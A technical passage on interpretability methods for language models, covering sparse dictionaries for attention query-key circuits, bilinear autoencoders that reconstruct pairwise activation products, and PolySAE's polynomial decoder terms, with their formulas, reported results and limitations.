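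An SAE trained on the residual stream may not be the most efficient dictionary for attention, because it also has to reconstruct properties that a given head ignores. Wynroe and Sharkey's 2024 post *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* therefore applied dictionary learning directly to the queries and keys. According to a reply in the discussion, an early trial that optimized ordinary reconstruction needed about 16,000 hidden units to reproduce the attention pattern well, as many as an SAE for the whole residual stream. The commenter took this as a sign that much of the variation within a head has no effect on attention, but added that these SAEs were probably not trained as well as they could have been.

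*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for a few low-dimensional subspaces in a head's queries and keys instead of a large dictionary. Its examples include heads that pick out items of a particular category and features that link related items in a text. The query-key score is linear in the query, so splitting the query into parts also splits the score and shows how much of the score the identified features leave unexplained.

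### Dictionaries that contain pairwise terms

Some recent autoencoders include products of inputs or features in the dictionary. They use much of the same algebra as bilinear layers, but they learn their weights by reconstructing a model's activations, so their interactions describe how those activations are arranged, not how any layer of the model computes them.

A bilinear autoencoder, as described by Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, replaces an SAE's features with products. Latent j (the counterpart of a feature) has the value

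fⱼ = (lⱼ·x)(rⱼ·x)

where lⱼ and rⱼ are learned vectors. This is the formula for a hidden neuron in a bilinear layer. The autoencoder uses these values to rebuild the matrix xxᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of coordinates of x, instead of x itself:

xxᵀ ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ lⱼrⱼᵀ

For a 512-dimensional activation, xxᵀ has 262,144 entries. Training doesn't need to construct it, however, because multiplying out the squared error gives

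Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢfⱼ (lᵢ·lⱼ)(rᵢ·rⱼ) − 2 Σⱼ fⱼ² + |x|⁴

which requires only the latents, the dot products of their vectors and the length of x.

Dooms and Gauderis wanted to find properties that don't correspond to a single direction. Any weighted sum of latents is a quadratic function of x, so a researcher can find the subspace it responds to from the autoencoder's weights alone. In one such subspace, activations for the first digits of a year formed a rough circle, and in another, shades of meaning of "new" formed a triangle. A third picked out negated verbs and looked more like an ordinary linear feature. Seeing these shapes, however, required running text through the model.

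There is one simple way to connect such a dictionary to a bilinear layer's weights. The score of an output feature, xᵀQx, is a weighted sum of the entries of xxᵀ. Substituting the autoencoder's reconstruction gives

score ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ (lⱼᵀ Q rⱼ)

Each latent then has a single coefficient for each output feature, and latents don't interact with each other, because the dictionary already contains the pairs. This follows from the algebra, but the result would be interpretable only if the latents had clear meanings. It would also inherit the autoencoder's reconstruction error, as the SAE version does.

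Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, instead keep the ordinary SAE encoder and add products of features to the decoder:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σᵢⱼₖ zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ

The vector bᵢⱼ is what the decoder adds when features i and j are active together, and cᵢⱼₖ does the same for three features. The motivating example is "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can add a "star" direction to a "coffee" direction, but the sum would be the same in a text that mentioned stars and coffee, so the SAE needs another feature to represent the company separately. The product term lets a PolySAE add a new direction for the combination.

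Learning a separate vector for every pair would take far too many parameters, so the pairs share a small number of directions:

bᵢⱼ = Σᵣ uᵢᵣuⱼᵣ cᵣ

Here uᵢᵣ measures how much feature i contributes to shared direction cᵣ. The formula resembles the one that produces feature interactions from eigenvectors. About 64 shared directions were usually enough. In GPT-2 small, the extra terms added 3% to the number of parameters.

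Across GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction error was about the same as for ordinary SAEs. The F1 score of classifiers that used the features rose by about 8% on average. Koromilas and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.06 between the learned interaction weights and how often features occurred together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of features in an ordinary SAE.

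The second figure is unsurprising, because covariance measures how features vary together. The first is more informative, because it makes it unlikely that the interaction weights merely reflect how often features co-occur. It doesn't show that the weights are meaningful, since random weights would also have a correlation near zero. Better evidence that they are meaningful comes from examples in which the terms matched recognisable combinations, and from experiments in which adding the learned directions to a model's activations steered its output towards the corresponding meaning.

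Even a perfect PolySAE would not show how the model formed the combination, since two models that produced the same activations through different weights would give the same PolySAE. Using a PolySAE as the input dictionary for a bilinear layer would also lose the method's main advantage. This is because the layer multiplies the reconstruction by itself, so its output would contain products of up to six feature activations.
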